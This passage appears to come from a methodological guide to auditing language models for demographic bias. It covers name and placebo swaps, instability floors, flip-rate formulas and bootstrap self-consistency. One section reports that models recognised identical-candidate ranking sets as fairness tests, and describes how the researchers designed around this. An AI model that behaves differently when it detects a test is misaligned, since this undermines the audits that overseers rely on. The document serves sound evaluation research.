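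Names look natural on a résumé, but a model may not connect a name with the intended group. Pronouns signal sex and have to change throughout the text, because a stray "he" in the woman's version is a contradiction that could itself change the decision. Indirect cues, such as dialect or earlier conversations, can be realistic but change much more of the text.

Changing two signals at once makes the result harder to interpret. *EQUITRIAGE* swapped the patient's name and stated gender together, and two models gave the less urgent rating to the woman more often than to the man, by a ratio of 2.15 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 1.34 for Gemini-3-Flash. When only the stated gender changed, the ratio was 1.57 for DeepSeek and 1.00 for Gemini. The combined swap alone would not have shown that the two models differed in what they responded to.

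The choice of signal can reverse an audit's conclusion. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million prompts to Llama-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2. The prompts asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request, or whether someone had broken the law. The researchers signalled the user's race through a first name, an explicit label, earlier conversations or African American Vernacular English, and the user's sex through the first three.

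Three tasks and three models gave nine combinations. In eight of them, at least two signals showed racial gaps in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. The same was true for sex in eight of the nine. Tonneau and colleagues then used the direction that most signals agreed on as the reference. An audit with a single signal would have contradicted that reference in 32.4 percent of cases for race and 22.6 percent for sex.

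One reason is that models recognise some signals far more often than others. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to infer the user's race, it identified Black users in 99.3 percent of prompts with an explicit label, but in only 9 to 36 percent of prompts with a name, depending on the list of names. With earlier conversations, the figure was below 2 percent for all three models. An audit that finds no effect of names may therefore have used names that the model did not associate with a group. (A model's stated guess is an imperfect guide, though, since a signal could affect its answer without leading it to name a race.)

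The signals also differ in ways unrelated to race. The reading level of the prompt predicted the answer in all nine combinations. Results for dialect, which also changes the wording of the request itself, differed from the majority most often. Results for names rarely differed from the majority, and three lists with few names in common produced nearly identical response patterns. The study is therefore stronger evidence against treating different kinds of signal as interchangeable than against using names.

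It seems best to start with the demographic signal that will appear in the system's real inputs, which for résumés is usually a name. A second kind of signal is a useful check, but the auditor should report its results separately, because an average could hide the two signals having opposite effects.

### Several names for each group

An audit that uses one name per group cannot separate the effect of the group from the effect of the name. Suppose "Greg" represents White men and "Jamal" represents Black men. The names may also differ in the age and class they suggest, in how common they are, and in whatever else the model associates with each.

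Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, asked small open models which of two names best fitted a sentence. Gender had the largest effect of the name traits they measured, followed by age, popularity and race. Some of the age effect is reasonable, because one sentence was about somebody celebrating a 45th birthday. The task measures associations rather than decisions, but it shows that models respond to several traits of a name at once.

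Using more names reduces the problem at a predictable rate. Suppose each name shifts the average score by its own amount, with standard deviation σ around the group's true average. If each of two groups has k names, the names alone add an error to the measured gap with standard deviation

σ√(2/k).

If the effects of individual names vary with a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two group averages has a standard error of about 1.41σ with one name per group, 0.63σ with five and 0.22σ with forty. Running the same names again does not reduce this error. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), which tests models on profiles of company founders, ran 216 versions 25 times each, or 5,400 calls for each run of a model. But it used only three names for each combination of sex and origin, and the researchers took these names from ChatGPT without validating them. The paper lists both points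 as limitations.

Young and Matthews used two names per group in their first study and compared seven combinations of race and sex with White men. When names were the only signal, Gemma 3 12B rated the pain of all seven groups slightly higher than that of White men, by 0.03 to 0.12 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Most of this apparent bias against White men came from one of the two reference names. The average difference was 0.133 points against Greg Baker but only 0.010 against Todd Walsh.

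The researchers did not test this difference formally, so it may be partly chance. Still, using several names matters most for the reference group, because an odd reference name shifts every comparison in the same direction.

Their audit's main results are mostly null. In the first study, with four models, no difference from White men remained significant after correction. The second covered 24 configurations of 17 models and added 50 cases from Q-Pain, a set written by a clinician, with ten names per group. None of its 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction across the whole study. Six were significant under a weaker correction within a single configuration. All six used explicit labels, and in each a Black patient received a higher pain rating or more opioid offers than a White man.

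The evidence against large differences is stronger for pain ratings than for opioid recommendations. On the Q-Pain cases, the data ruled out a difference of more than a quarter of a point in 237 of 238 comparisons of pain ratings, whereas the first study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid recommendations. These are all averages, so opposite effects could cancel out. But changing the patient's identity altered answers only slightly more often than rerunning the same case did, which is some evidence against large hidden effects.

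*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of models that act on applications, uses five names for each combination of race and sex. Where possible, it gives men and women of the same race the same surname, so that a comparison by sex changes only the first name. The analysis drops each name in turn to check whether the result depends on any single name. Five names and this check seem a reasonable minimum. Nghiem and colleagues used a much larger pool, taken from lists that other researchers had validated against voter and mortgage records.

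### How many versions of each case

Comparing two groups takes two versions of each case, while comparing every combination of four racial groups and two sexes takes eight. The safest design shows every case under every name. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) paired each of 12 applications with each of 40 names in three fields (hiring, lending and medical triage), which gave 480 versions per field.

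If that is too expensive, each case should at least appear equally often under each group's names. Vohra and Ravikiran saw the effect of not doing this in a side experiment on the wording of the instructions, where each application received only some of the names. By chance, Black names went to weaker applications, whose baseline ratings averaged 2.96 out of 5, against 3.39 for those with White names. As a result, one rewording seemed to penalise Black names by about a third of a standard deviation. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the penalty fell to 0.01.

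### Placebo swaps

A placebo swap, the control that leaves the suggested group the same, need not be a change of name. The procedure has four steps:

1. Replace the name with another from the same group, such as "Todd Walsh" for "Greg Baker", to see how much any new name matters.
2. Reword part of the case without changing its meaning, and alter about as much text as the demographic swap does.
3. Change an irrelevant attribute, such as a hobby, to see whether the system reacts to any new personal detail.
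4. Compute the flip rate for each placebo on the same cases as the demographic swap, and compare the rates.

Suppose replacing the name in each case with one from another group flips 120 of 1,000 decisions, and replacing it with a different name from the same group flips 100. The flip rate for the demographic swap is 12 percent, but that is only two percentage points higher than the rate for the same-group swap. To check whether the difference could be chance, the auditor can resample whole cases, keeping both swaps of each case together.

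A placebo for an explicit label should be an irrelevant word inserted in the same place as the label. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) inserted "White", "Black" or the placebo "standing" into the same texts and measured the change in F1, an accuracy score. Averaged over five models, F1 rose by 0.025 with "White" and 0.102 with "Black", and fell by 0.008 with "standing". The shifts with "White" and "Black" are therefore not explained by the insertion of a word alone. But a different placebo word might have had a different effect, just as a different name might.

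In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) describe controls for medical systems, including an irrelevant attribute, a rare word and a rerun of the identical text. They also gave all patient descriptions the same number of words. In an earlier design, the text for patients with limited English differed in form as well as content, so a changed decision could have come from either.

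### When a paraphrase matters as much as gender

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show in *Compared to What?* how much a placebo can change the interpretation of an audit. From MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, they took 919 diagnosis questions in which the patient's gender should not matter. They swapped every gendered word in each question. As a placebo, they separately paraphrased one sentence, changing about the same share of the text.

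| Model | Answer changed after gender swap | Answer changed after paraphrase | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.272 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.038 |

Without the paraphrase for comparison, the smaller model would have looked very sensitive to gender. The larger model did react more to gender than to paraphrasing, but by only 1.4 percentage points.

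Asked whether patients could manage at home, a model changed 6 percent of its answers when a paraphrase altered 5 percent of the text, and 14 percent when the paraphrase altered 60 percent. A paraphrase used as a baseline can therefore hide a real effect of gender if it changes too much text, or make ordinary sensitivity to wording look like bias if it changes too little.

Yang and colleagues also repeated an earlier study of medical advice, using 100 patient descriptions and two Llama models. Only 5 of 120 tests showed a larger effect than paraphrasing, and all five involved exaggerated, colourful language rather than gender. Rerunning the identical prompt was not a sufficient control. In 14 of 24 combinations of change, question and model, the effect exceeded the variation between reruns, but in 12 of those 14 it did not exceed the effect of a paraphrase.

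To check that their method could detect an effect, the researchers asked the models whether the patient was male. Swapping the patient's gender changed 87 percent of the smaller model's answers and 96 percent of the larger one's. Adding a year to the patient's age had almost no effect, as expected.

These results don't prove that gender has no effect. With only 100 descriptions, the repeated study could easily miss a small effect, and paraphrases that accidentally change the meaning raise the rate of changed answers that gender's effect is compared with. These rates are also averages, so they could be equal even if gender reliably changed the answers to one set of questions while paraphrasing changed the answers to another set at random. Repeated runs with several paraphrases of each question could separate a reliable gender effect from random changes.

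A model can also have a consistent bias when demographic swaps change its answers only slightly more often than paraphrases do. Yang and colleagues asked a model whether short biographies described professors or nurses. Swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, but making the person female lowered the model's log-odds of answering "professor" by about 0.5 on average. That shift was usually too small to change the answer.

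### Names compared with credentials and framing

*When Names Change Verdicts* compares how demographic, authority and framing swaps affect the decisions of eleven models. An authority swap might attribute the same investment advice to a JP Morgan analyst or to an amateur's blog. A framing swap might replace a 95 percent survival rate with a 5 percent death rate. On average, demographic swaps flipped 2.2 percent of decisions, authority swaps 5.8 percent and framing swaps 5.0 percent. In finance, authority and framing swaps each flipped more than 20 percent.

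In 300 control pairs that differed only in punctuation or a single synonym, the decision changed about 5 percent of the time. Demographic swaps changed decisions less often than this baseline in all ten fields, from hiring to healthcare. But the baseline is probably too high for the cases used in the demographic swaps. If harmless edits flipped 5 percent of those decisions, name swaps should have flipped about as many, but they flipped only 2.2 percent. Making the harmless edits to the same cases would have avoided this problem.

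The comparison with authority also needs care, because the source of advice can be a legitimate reason to trust it. The estimates for single fields are rough because each is based on only about 110 decisions. The scenarios may also understate the effect of names. GPT-5.2 changed 7.5 percent of its decisions in 200 cases built from the records of real criminal defendants, compared with 3.7 percent for all eleven models combined on invented criminal cases.

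### When the model recognises the test

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether an audit's format affects its result. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. The researchers sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, asking them to rate applications from 1 to 5, make yes-or-no decisions or rank four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, and the reversal seen in the earlier study did not appear.

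When all four candidates had the same application under different names, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a fairness or bias test in 89 percent of cases. They also tied every set in which the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and described those sets as fairness tests just as often, so the ties don't show that they were hiding a preference. Because the instructions allowed ties and a tie is a reasonable answer for identical applications, such a test cannot show whether the model has a preference.

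To get around this, the researchers ranked candidates of different quality together, and balanced the sets so that each race appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position. The models described only 2 percent of these sets as fairness tests. When the question listed "a test of fairness" among several options, the models chose it for 70 percent of the sets, but they also chose it for 74 percent of placebo sets with no demographic contrast, so the option itself seems to have prompted the answer. Showing the versions one at a time in separate sessions is simpler, and no model spontaneously described a single application as a fairness test.

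The order of the candidates also mattered. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect on rank was 0.049. The estimates are too uncertain to show which effect is larger. In the name-choice experiment by Bhetwal and colleagues, order had a larger effect than any trait of the names. If one group's names always come first, the auditor will mistake the effect of order for bias, so the auditor should rotate the order or avoid side-by-side comparisons.

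### Planted disparities

When an audit finds no disparity, the system may be fair or the audit may not be sensitive enough. To tell which, the auditor can change the recorded results so that one group does worse by a known amount, then run the same analysis and see whether it recovers that amount. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with their medical triage rankings.

| Planted gap (rank positions) | Recovered gap | 95% confidence interval |
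|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis reliably detected gaps of 0.25 positions or more, but the largest ranking penalty in the charitable-aid study was 0.067. Although the researchers detected no gap in triage, they could not rule out a penalty of that size there or in lending. In hiring, they collected 12,000 more ranked places, which put an upper bound of 0.052 positions on any penalty for Black names.

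Adding an artificial gap to the results tests whether the analysis can detect one, but not whether the model registered the names. To test that, the auditor needs a question whose answer should change with the signal, such as Yang and colleagues' question about the patient's sex.

The planted effect should also be the kind the audit is meant to find. Vohra and Ravikiran compared group averages in all 36 of their tests, and they planted gaps between those averages. An auditor looking for symmetric instability should instead plant flips that cancel out, for example by reversing 5 percent of decisions in favour of each group. The selection gap will stay the same, and the auditor can check whether the measure of individual effects detects the flips.

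## Measuring how often the system disagrees with itself

Most language models choose each word partly at random, so a model can accept a résumé on one run and reject it on the next. If an auditor changes the name between the two runs, some decisions will flip even if the model ignores names. An auditor who finds a flip rate of 12 percent can't tell how much of it comes from the name change without knowing the instability floor, which is the flip rate between two runs of the same input.

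A system's average can stay steady even when many of its individual decisions change between runs. Suppose a system selects each of 1,000 résumés with a probability of 30 percent, independently on every run. It will select about 300 each time, but about 42 percent of the individual decisions will differ between two runs. Bellibatlu and colleagues make this point about a medical audit by Omar and colleagues, who reran 100 patient cases five times and found no significant difference between the repetitions. The decisions in individual cases could still have changed often.

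### What a real effect adds to the flip rate

Take a single résumé. Suppose the system selects it with probability p under name A and q under name B, and that the runs are independent. A flip can happen in two ways. Either the system selects the résumé under A and rejects it under B, which has probability p(1 − q), or it does the reverse, which has probability q(1 − p). Therefore

flip rate = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq.

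By the same reasoning, two runs under name A disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs under name B with probability 2q(1 − q). These are the two floors, and their mean is

mean floor = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) = p + q − p² − q².

Subtracting the mean floor from the flip rate leaves p² + q² − 2pq, which is (p − q)². So

flip rate = mean floor + (p − q)².

The difference p − q is the size of the case-level effect, and Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that it enters the flip rate only as a square, (p − q)². If p is 0.4 and q is 0.6, both floors are 0.48 and the flip rate is 0.52. The name changes the applicant's chances by 20 percentage points, but the flip rate is only four points above the floor.

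| Chance under A | Chance under B | Mean floor | Flip rate | Excess over the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 45% | 55% | 49.5% | 50.5% | 1 point |
| 40% | 60% | 48% | 52% | 4 points |
| 25% | 75% | 37.5% | 62.5% | 25 points |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100 points |

The last row shows a system with no randomness. When a system samples its output, small effects are very hard to see in the flip rate. A 10-point gap in selection rates raises the flip rate by only one point. If every case were like the second row, an auditor would need about 10,000 pairs for that rise to reach two standard errors, even if the floor were known exactly. About 200 pairs would be enough to detect the gap in selection rates itself.

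A flip rate equal to the floor is therefore not evidence of fairness. In an audit of a few hundred résumés, the two rates could easily match even if one name lowered every applicant's chances by 10 percentage points. When the effects all go in one direction, a test that tracks direction is much more sensitive.

Opposite effects can cancel out in the selection gap, but they still raise the flip rate. Suppose name A raises the chances of half the applicants by 20 points and lowers those of the other half by 20. The selection gap is zero, but the flip rate exceeds the floor by four points, because the excess is the average across cases of the squared effect. An excess of four points could also come from a 20-point effect in the same direction on everyone, or from a complete reversal in 4 percent of cases and no effect on the rest.

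To distinguish the effect of a name from random variation, the auditor has to run each case many times under each name. Ten runs per name give only a rough estimate for a single résumé, since the standard error of the difference between two names can be as large as 22 percentage points.

The auditor also has to measure the floor under both names. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.8, the flip rate is 44 percent, and the floor is 48 percent under name A and 32 percent under name B. An auditor who reran only the name A version would see a flip rate below the floor and might conclude that the name has no effect. The mean of the two floors is 40 percent, so the excess is four percentage points, which matches the formula.

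### Measured floors

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how often a simulated medical agent's decisions change when its input stays the same. In five successive calls, a language model rates the urgency of an invented patient's case, orders tests, decides on admission and intensive care, prescribes pain relief, and writes up referral and follow-up. The researchers recorded six yes-or-no decisions per patient. They ran each of 16 patient descriptions ten times with the same instructions. The software identified their main model as Claude Haiku 4.5.

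Ten runs give 45 pairs. If the decision is "yes" in k of the ten runs, the share of pairs that disagree is k(10 − k)/45, which on average equals 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a "yes" on a single run. Across all patients and decisions, 374 of 4,320 pairs disagreed, or 8.7 percent (95 percent confidence interval 5.6 to 11.7).

| Decision | Floor | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Move to intensive care | 2.2% | 0 to 6.7% |
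| Prescribe any opioid | 2.5% | 0 to 6.2% |
| Refer to another service | 7.5% | 0 to 16.7% |
| Rate as highly urgent | 7.6% | 0 to 17.1% |
| Admit to hospital | 14.2% | 5.1 to 24.2% |
| Advise caution with controlled substances | 17.9% | 6.4 to 29.6% |

Because the floors differ so much, the pooled figure is a poor baseline for any one decision. Suppose a demographic swap flipped 8 percent of the intensive-care decisions and 15 percent of the cautions. Compared with the pooled 8.7 percent, the intensive-care rate would look like noise and the caution rate like a possible effect. But the intensive-care rate is more than three times its own floor, while the caution rate is below its floor.

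The instability was also uneven. The 16 patients and six decisions give 96 combinations, and in 75 of them the model gave the same decision in all ten runs. In the other 21, two runs picked at random disagreed about 40 percent of the time, not far from the 50 percent expected from coin tosses.

Some of this disagreement may not be random error. The instructions did not define when a doctor should be cautious with controlled substances, so the model may have interpreted the question differently from run to run. Excluding that decision lowers the pooled floor to 6.8 percent. Later decisions also depend on earlier ones, so their floors include any variation from the earlier steps. An auditor of a multi-step system should rerun the whole process, because rerunning only the last step would miss that variation.

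The researchers repeated the measurement with five other models, using the same patients and prompts.

| Model | Size (parameters) | Pooled floor | Least stable decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 2.5% | Caution (10.4%) |
| Claude Sonnet | Undisclosed | 6.7% | Caution (20.0%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Undisclosed | 8.7% | Caution (17.9%) |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 9.5% | High urgency (26.5%) |
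| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 21.5% | High urgency (43.9%) |
| Phi-3 Mini | 3.8 billion | 23.7% | Referral (44.4%) |

The two smallest models of known size have the lowest and the highest floors. Phi-3 Mini was least stable on referrals, while Mistral never changed a referral decision in ten runs. Each model ran at its default settings, so the settings may explain some of the differences. Either way, an auditor can't use a floor measured on another model.

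Chalehchaleh and colleagues found a flip rate of 23.6 percent for Llama-3.2 3B in their fact-checking experiment. Llama 3.1 and Phi-3 Mini changed their answers about as often when the input stayed the same. The tasks are very different, so this does not explain those flips, but a rate of that size could arise without any effect of gender.

Sixteen patients is a very small sample, and running each case ten times does not make up for that. For the main model, only two of the six decisions have a floor whose confidence interval excludes zero. An earlier attempt with four patients gave a pooled floor of 13.6 percent, and two of the decisions never changed. When the researchers recomputed the floor from the first 4, 8, 12 and 16 patients in a random order, they got 3.9, 6.2, 9.4 and 8.7 percent, so the estimate had not clearly settled.

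The percentages also depend on the choice of patients. The researchers wrote some of the 16 cases to be clear and others to be borderline, and a hospital's real patients would have a different mix. The exact percentages therefore apply only to these cases, but the findings that floors can be large and that they vary between models are solid.

### A control that flipped five decisions out of 24

Before these measurements, Bellibatlu and colleagues ran a small pilot with four patients. They compared a reference description of each patient with an exact copy and with five versions that differed in race, sex, insurance or knowledge of English. They ran each version once, so each comparison covered 24 decisions.

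| Version compared with the reference | Decisions that flipped |
|---|---|
| Exact copy | 5 of 24 |
| Black woman on Medicaid | 6 of 24 |
| White man with limited English | 4 of 24 |
| Black man | 3 of 24 |
| White woman | 1 of 24 |
| White man on Medicaid | 0 of 24 |

(Medicaid is the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.)

The decision flipped six times out of 24 for the Black woman, only one more than for the exact copy used as a control. Without that control, the six flips might have looked like evidence of bias.

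However, the control did not compare identical requests at the prescribing step. The model declined the reference request there, so the researchers sent it again with an added explanation that the patients were invented. They did not add this explanation to the exact copy or the other versions. Two of the six decisions come from that step, so the different wording may have caused some of the five flips, and the figure is not a reliable baseline for how often the system disagrees with itself.

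The same fault undermines the pilot's most suggestive result. The advice on controlled substances flipped for three of the four patients in two of the comparisons, the Black woman on Medicaid and the White man with limited English. At the 17.9 percent floor the researchers later measured for this decision, three or more flips out of four would occur by chance only about 2 percent of the time. But the prompts differed in more than the patient's identity, so the cause of the flips is unknown. The researchers have since changed their software to reuse one fixed instruction at each step. Any audit can guard against this problem by saving every prompt in full and checking that the control prompts match character for character.

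### Baselines in a call centre and an emergency department

Call centres have begun to use language models to grade their staff. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) tested 18 models on 3,000 real call transcripts. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the employee had greeted the customer. The researchers changed 13 kinds of detail that should not affect the answers, including demographic details such as the employee's name or religion, and others such as past performance scores or how formally the employee spoke. They also ran the original transcripts repeatedly to obtain a baseline.

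| Model | Flip rate, all 13 kinds of change | Flip rate, employee's gender only | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 5.41% | 3.43% | 1.33% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 10.57% | 9.63% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.88% | 11.76% | 9.00% |

Haiku and DeepSeek have almost the same overall flip rate. Haiku always gave the same answer to the same transcript, so all of its flips were responses to the changed text. Most of DeepSeek's flips would have happened even if the transcript had stayed the same.

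The baseline also changes the comparison between Sonnet and DeepSeek. When only the employee's gender changes, DeepSeek flips more than three times as often as Sonnet, mostly because DeepSeek is unreliable. If the baseline is the same for the altered transcripts as for the originals, the flip rate exceeds it by 2.1 points for Sonnet and 2.8 points for DeepSeek, so the typical effect of the gender change is about the same size in both models.

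Mayilvaghanan and colleagues conclude that the models react to the changes systematically rather than at random. The baselines support this only to the extent that they show the altered text causes additional flips. They do not show that the flips favour one group, or that the demographic meaning of the text causes them. A model with a baseline of zero may still react to any harmless rewording, and only a placebo swap can reveal this.

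Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, used repeated runs to decide which models they could audit. They asked ten models to rate the urgency of 352 real emergency visits by children, on a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5. They ran each model five times with random word choice turned off. Seven models gave exactly the same ratings every time, and two others gave matching ratings in more than 99 percent of pairs.

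The tenth model, MedGemma-4B-PT, gave the same rating in only 27.6 percent of pairs, and its ratings differed by 1.52 levels on average. Choosing one of the five levels at random would give 20 percent agreement and an average difference of 1.6 levels, so the model did little better than guessing. Aljohani and colleagues left it out of the bias tests.

That was sensible, because a comparison based on single runs would have measured almost only noise. An audit should still report such a model prominently, because a system that assigns urgency almost at random is unfit for use, whether or not it treats groups equally. The case also shows why an auditor should measure the floor even when the settings are supposed to remove randomness.

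The relation between floor and flip rate also holds for ratings with several levels. If the system gives level i with probability pᵢ under one version and qᵢ under the other, then

flip rate = mean floor + ½ Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)².

With two outcomes, this reduces to the earlier formula.

A system with a floor of zero can still be unstable in other ways. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave identical ratings in all five runs, but adding one phrase about the patient's background changed its rating in 40.75 percent of tests. The new rating was more urgent in 20.41 percent of tests and less urgent in 20.34 percent, so the changes almost cancelled out.

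These tests compared the same case with and without an added phrase, so some of the changes may be a reaction to any extra text. Some phrases also concerned non-demographic matters, such as arrival by ambulance, which can be a legitimate reason for a different rating. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often decisions flip between groups. But the model's reruns never disagreed, so sampling noise is very unlikely to explain the changes.

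### Six groups cannot share a floor with two runs

An audit with more than two groups often reports the range of scores in each matched set, which is the highest score minus the lowest. Comparing this range with the average difference between two runs of the same input is a mistake. *AgentFairBench* describes this mistake in its own earlier draft, where the researchers divided the range across six names by a two-run difference, got a ratio of about 2.4, and interpreted it as a substantial disparity.

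The highest and lowest of six random numbers are usually further apart than two random numbers are. If the noise in the scores follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, two runs differ by 1.128σ on average, while the average range of six runs is 2.534σ, which is 2.25 times as large even if the names have no effect. Nearly all of the apparent disparity in the draft came from comparing the range of six scores with the difference between two.

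Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem if the audit counts a case as unstable whenever its six versions don't all get the same decision. If names have no effect and each version is selected with probability π, the chance that six decisions are not all the same is 1 − π⁶ − (1 − π)⁶, and the chance that two decisions differ is 2π(1 − π). At a selection probability of 50 percent, these chances are 96.9 and 50 percent, a ratio of 1.94. At 10 percent, they are 46.9 and 18 percent, a ratio of 2.60.

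| Versions compared | Scores with normal noise | Decisions, 50% selected | Decisions, 10% selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 1.91 |
| 6 | 2.25 | 1.94 | 2.60 |
| 8 | 2.52 | 1.98 | 3.16 |

(Each figure is the factor by which chance alone makes the result larger than a two-run comparison.)

Ranges need this correction, but a flip rate averaged over pairs does not, because each pair of names corresponds to one pair of runs. The résumé experiment by Nghiem and colleagues reported score ranges across eight names, so the correction applies there. If the GPT-4o-mini judge's scores had differed by 0.2 points between two runs of the same résumé, chance would have produced a range of about 0.5 across eight names, assuming normally distributed noise. The measured range was 0.53. The actual difference between runs is unknown, but a small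 one would be enough to account for the whole range.

The remedy is to calculate the floor from as many scores as there are groups. An auditor with six groups can run the same version six times and use the range of those scores as the floor, or run each version a few times and use the observed noise to simulate sets of six. *AgentFairBench* takes the second approach and simulates each case with its own level of noise, since pooling cases with different noise levels would make the floor too high. With these corrections, the median ratio of the spread across names to the floor was 0.88 in its tests, so in a typical test the six names produced no more spread than noise alone would.

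The ratio is meaningless when a system almost always gives the same answer to the same input, because the auditor is dividing by a number close to zero. Six of the tests with Llama 3.1 8B produced large ratios for this reason. It is better to report the range and the floor separately for such a system.

### Chance in the training data

Rerunning a finished model measures only the randomness in its answers. A conventional classifier, such as one that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, gives the same answer every time it is run on the same case, so its measured disagreement with itself is zero. But the developer trained it on one sample of past cases, and a different sample might have produced a classifier that decides differently about the same person.

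Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, studied this form of chance in the kind of classifiers that fairness research mostly covered before language models. In one example, they trained 100 logistic regressions on different random samples of the COMPAS records of criminal defendants. All 100 models predicted that one defendant would reoffend. For another defendant, the models were so divided that the prediction depended on which one the developer happened to use.

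Their measure, self-consistency, is the probability that two models from the same training procedure, trained on different samples, make the same prediction about a person. Since a researcher normally has only one data set, they estimate it with the bootstrap:

1. Set aside some of the people as a test set.
2. Draw a new training set at random from the remaining records, with replacement, so that some records appear several times and others not at all.
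3. Train a model on it, and repeat until there are B models, usually 101.
4. For each person in the test set, count how many models predict "yes" (B₁) and how many predict "no" (B₀).

The estimate for that person is

self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / [B(B − 1)].

The term after the minus sign is the share of pairs of models that disagree. It is the same calculation as for the instability floor, but with 101 retrained models instead of ten reruns. Self-consistency is 1 if the models are unanimous, about 0.68 if they split 81 to 20, and just under 0.5 if they split 51 to 50.

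When random forests (classifiers that combine many decision trees) were trained on the COMPAS records, about half of the defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7, meaning that roughly a fifth or more of the models disagreed with the majority. For nearly a quarter of defendants, it was close to 0.5, so the prediction was essentially arbitrary. Yet the average differences in error rates between racial groups were fairly small, and self-consistency was nearly the same for each group. An auditor who checked only one trained model's group error rates would have missed this disagreement.

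Inconsistency can also affect one group more than another. In Old Adult, a standard data set for predicting people's income, most predictions had a self-consistency above 0.9, but predictions for men were less consistent than those for women.

Cooper and colleagues then repeated the analysis across the data sets that researchers commonly use to test fairness methods. Once they accounted for arbitrariness, most of these tasks were close to fair by the usual error-rate metrics, even without a method to make them fairer. Researchers who train only one or a few models can therefore mistake chance variation from sampling for a real disparity, then credit their method with removing it. This criticism applies to the evidence from those data sets and does not imply that deployed systems are fair.

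As a remedy, they also proposed training many models, combining their predictions, and abstaining from a decision when self-consistency is too low. This made the remaining predictions more consistent and more accurate. But somebody still has to decide the cases on which the system abstains, and if one group's predictions are less consistent, more of its members will have their cases decided this way. High self-consistency doesn't guarantee a correct decision, since 101 models can all make the same mistake.

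Few auditors could apply the bootstrap to a large language model, because they would have to train it dozens of times. They can compare successive versions on the same cases, although new versions usually differ in much more than the sample of training data. The result of a name swap may not hold for the next version, so auditors should repeat the swap and the floor measurement after an update.

A closely related idea is predictive multiplicity, where several models are about equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Cooper and colleagues argue that this framing moves the arbitrariness into the choice between models. Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) showed in *Individual Arbitrariness and Group Fairness* that optimising a model only for accuracy and group fairness can increase predictive multiplicity. A developer who closes the gap between two groups may therefore make more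 individual decisions depend on which model training happened to produce.

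## Telling one-directional bias from effects that cancel and from chance

If an auditor runs a system on matched cases and finds the same selection rate for both groups, chance alone may decide which version of a case succeeds. Alternatively, the name may help some applicants and hurt others by the same amount, or the system may be more erratic with one group's applications than with the other's.

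In each of these examples, the system selects half of the résumés under either name:

- Chance alone: every résumé has a 50 percent chance under both names.
- Opposite effects: half of the résumés have a 40 percent chance under name A and 60 percent under name B. For the other half, the chances are reversed.
- More variable under name B: strong résumés have a 90 percent chance under name A and 60 percent under name B, while weak ones have 10 and 40 percent. Decisions under name B are closer to coin tosses.

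For comparison, the last row of the table shows a one-directional bias, where every résumé has a 40 percent chance under name A and a 60 percent chance under name B.

| Situation | Net difference | Floor, name A | Floor, name B | Flip rate | Excess over mean floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance alone | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Opposite effects | 0 | 48% | 48% | 52% | 4 points |
| More variable under B | 0 | 18% | 48% | 42% | 9 points |
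| One-directional bias | 20 points | 48% | 48% | 52% | 4 points |

The raw flip rate is a poor way to distinguish these cases. It is lowest, at 42 percent, in the example where the name has the largest effects. The examples of opposite effects and one-directional bias have the same flip rate and the same floors, so only the net difference distinguishes them.

Repeated runs distinguish the remaining possibilities. If the differences are due only to chance, each résumé's selection rates under the two names converge as the runs accumulate. If changing the name helps some résumés and hurts others, some consistently do better under name A and others under name B. If decisions are more variable under name B, repeated runs of the same résumé give different decisions more often under that name.

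For yes-or-no decisions, a difference in variability between names is also a real case-level effect. The variability of decisions on a single résumé depends only on its chance of selection, so it can't differ between names unless the name changes that chance. Scores, however, can vary more under one name even if no résumé's mean score changes, and a cutoff can then turn that difference in spread into a gap in selection rates.

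### Testing direction with two groups

The exact McNemar test checks whether flips favour one group. It ignores the pairs in which both versions got the same decision. If neither group has an overall advantage, each remaining pair is equally likely to favour either one, like a fair coin. With n flips, of which the larger share b favours one group, the two-sided p-value is

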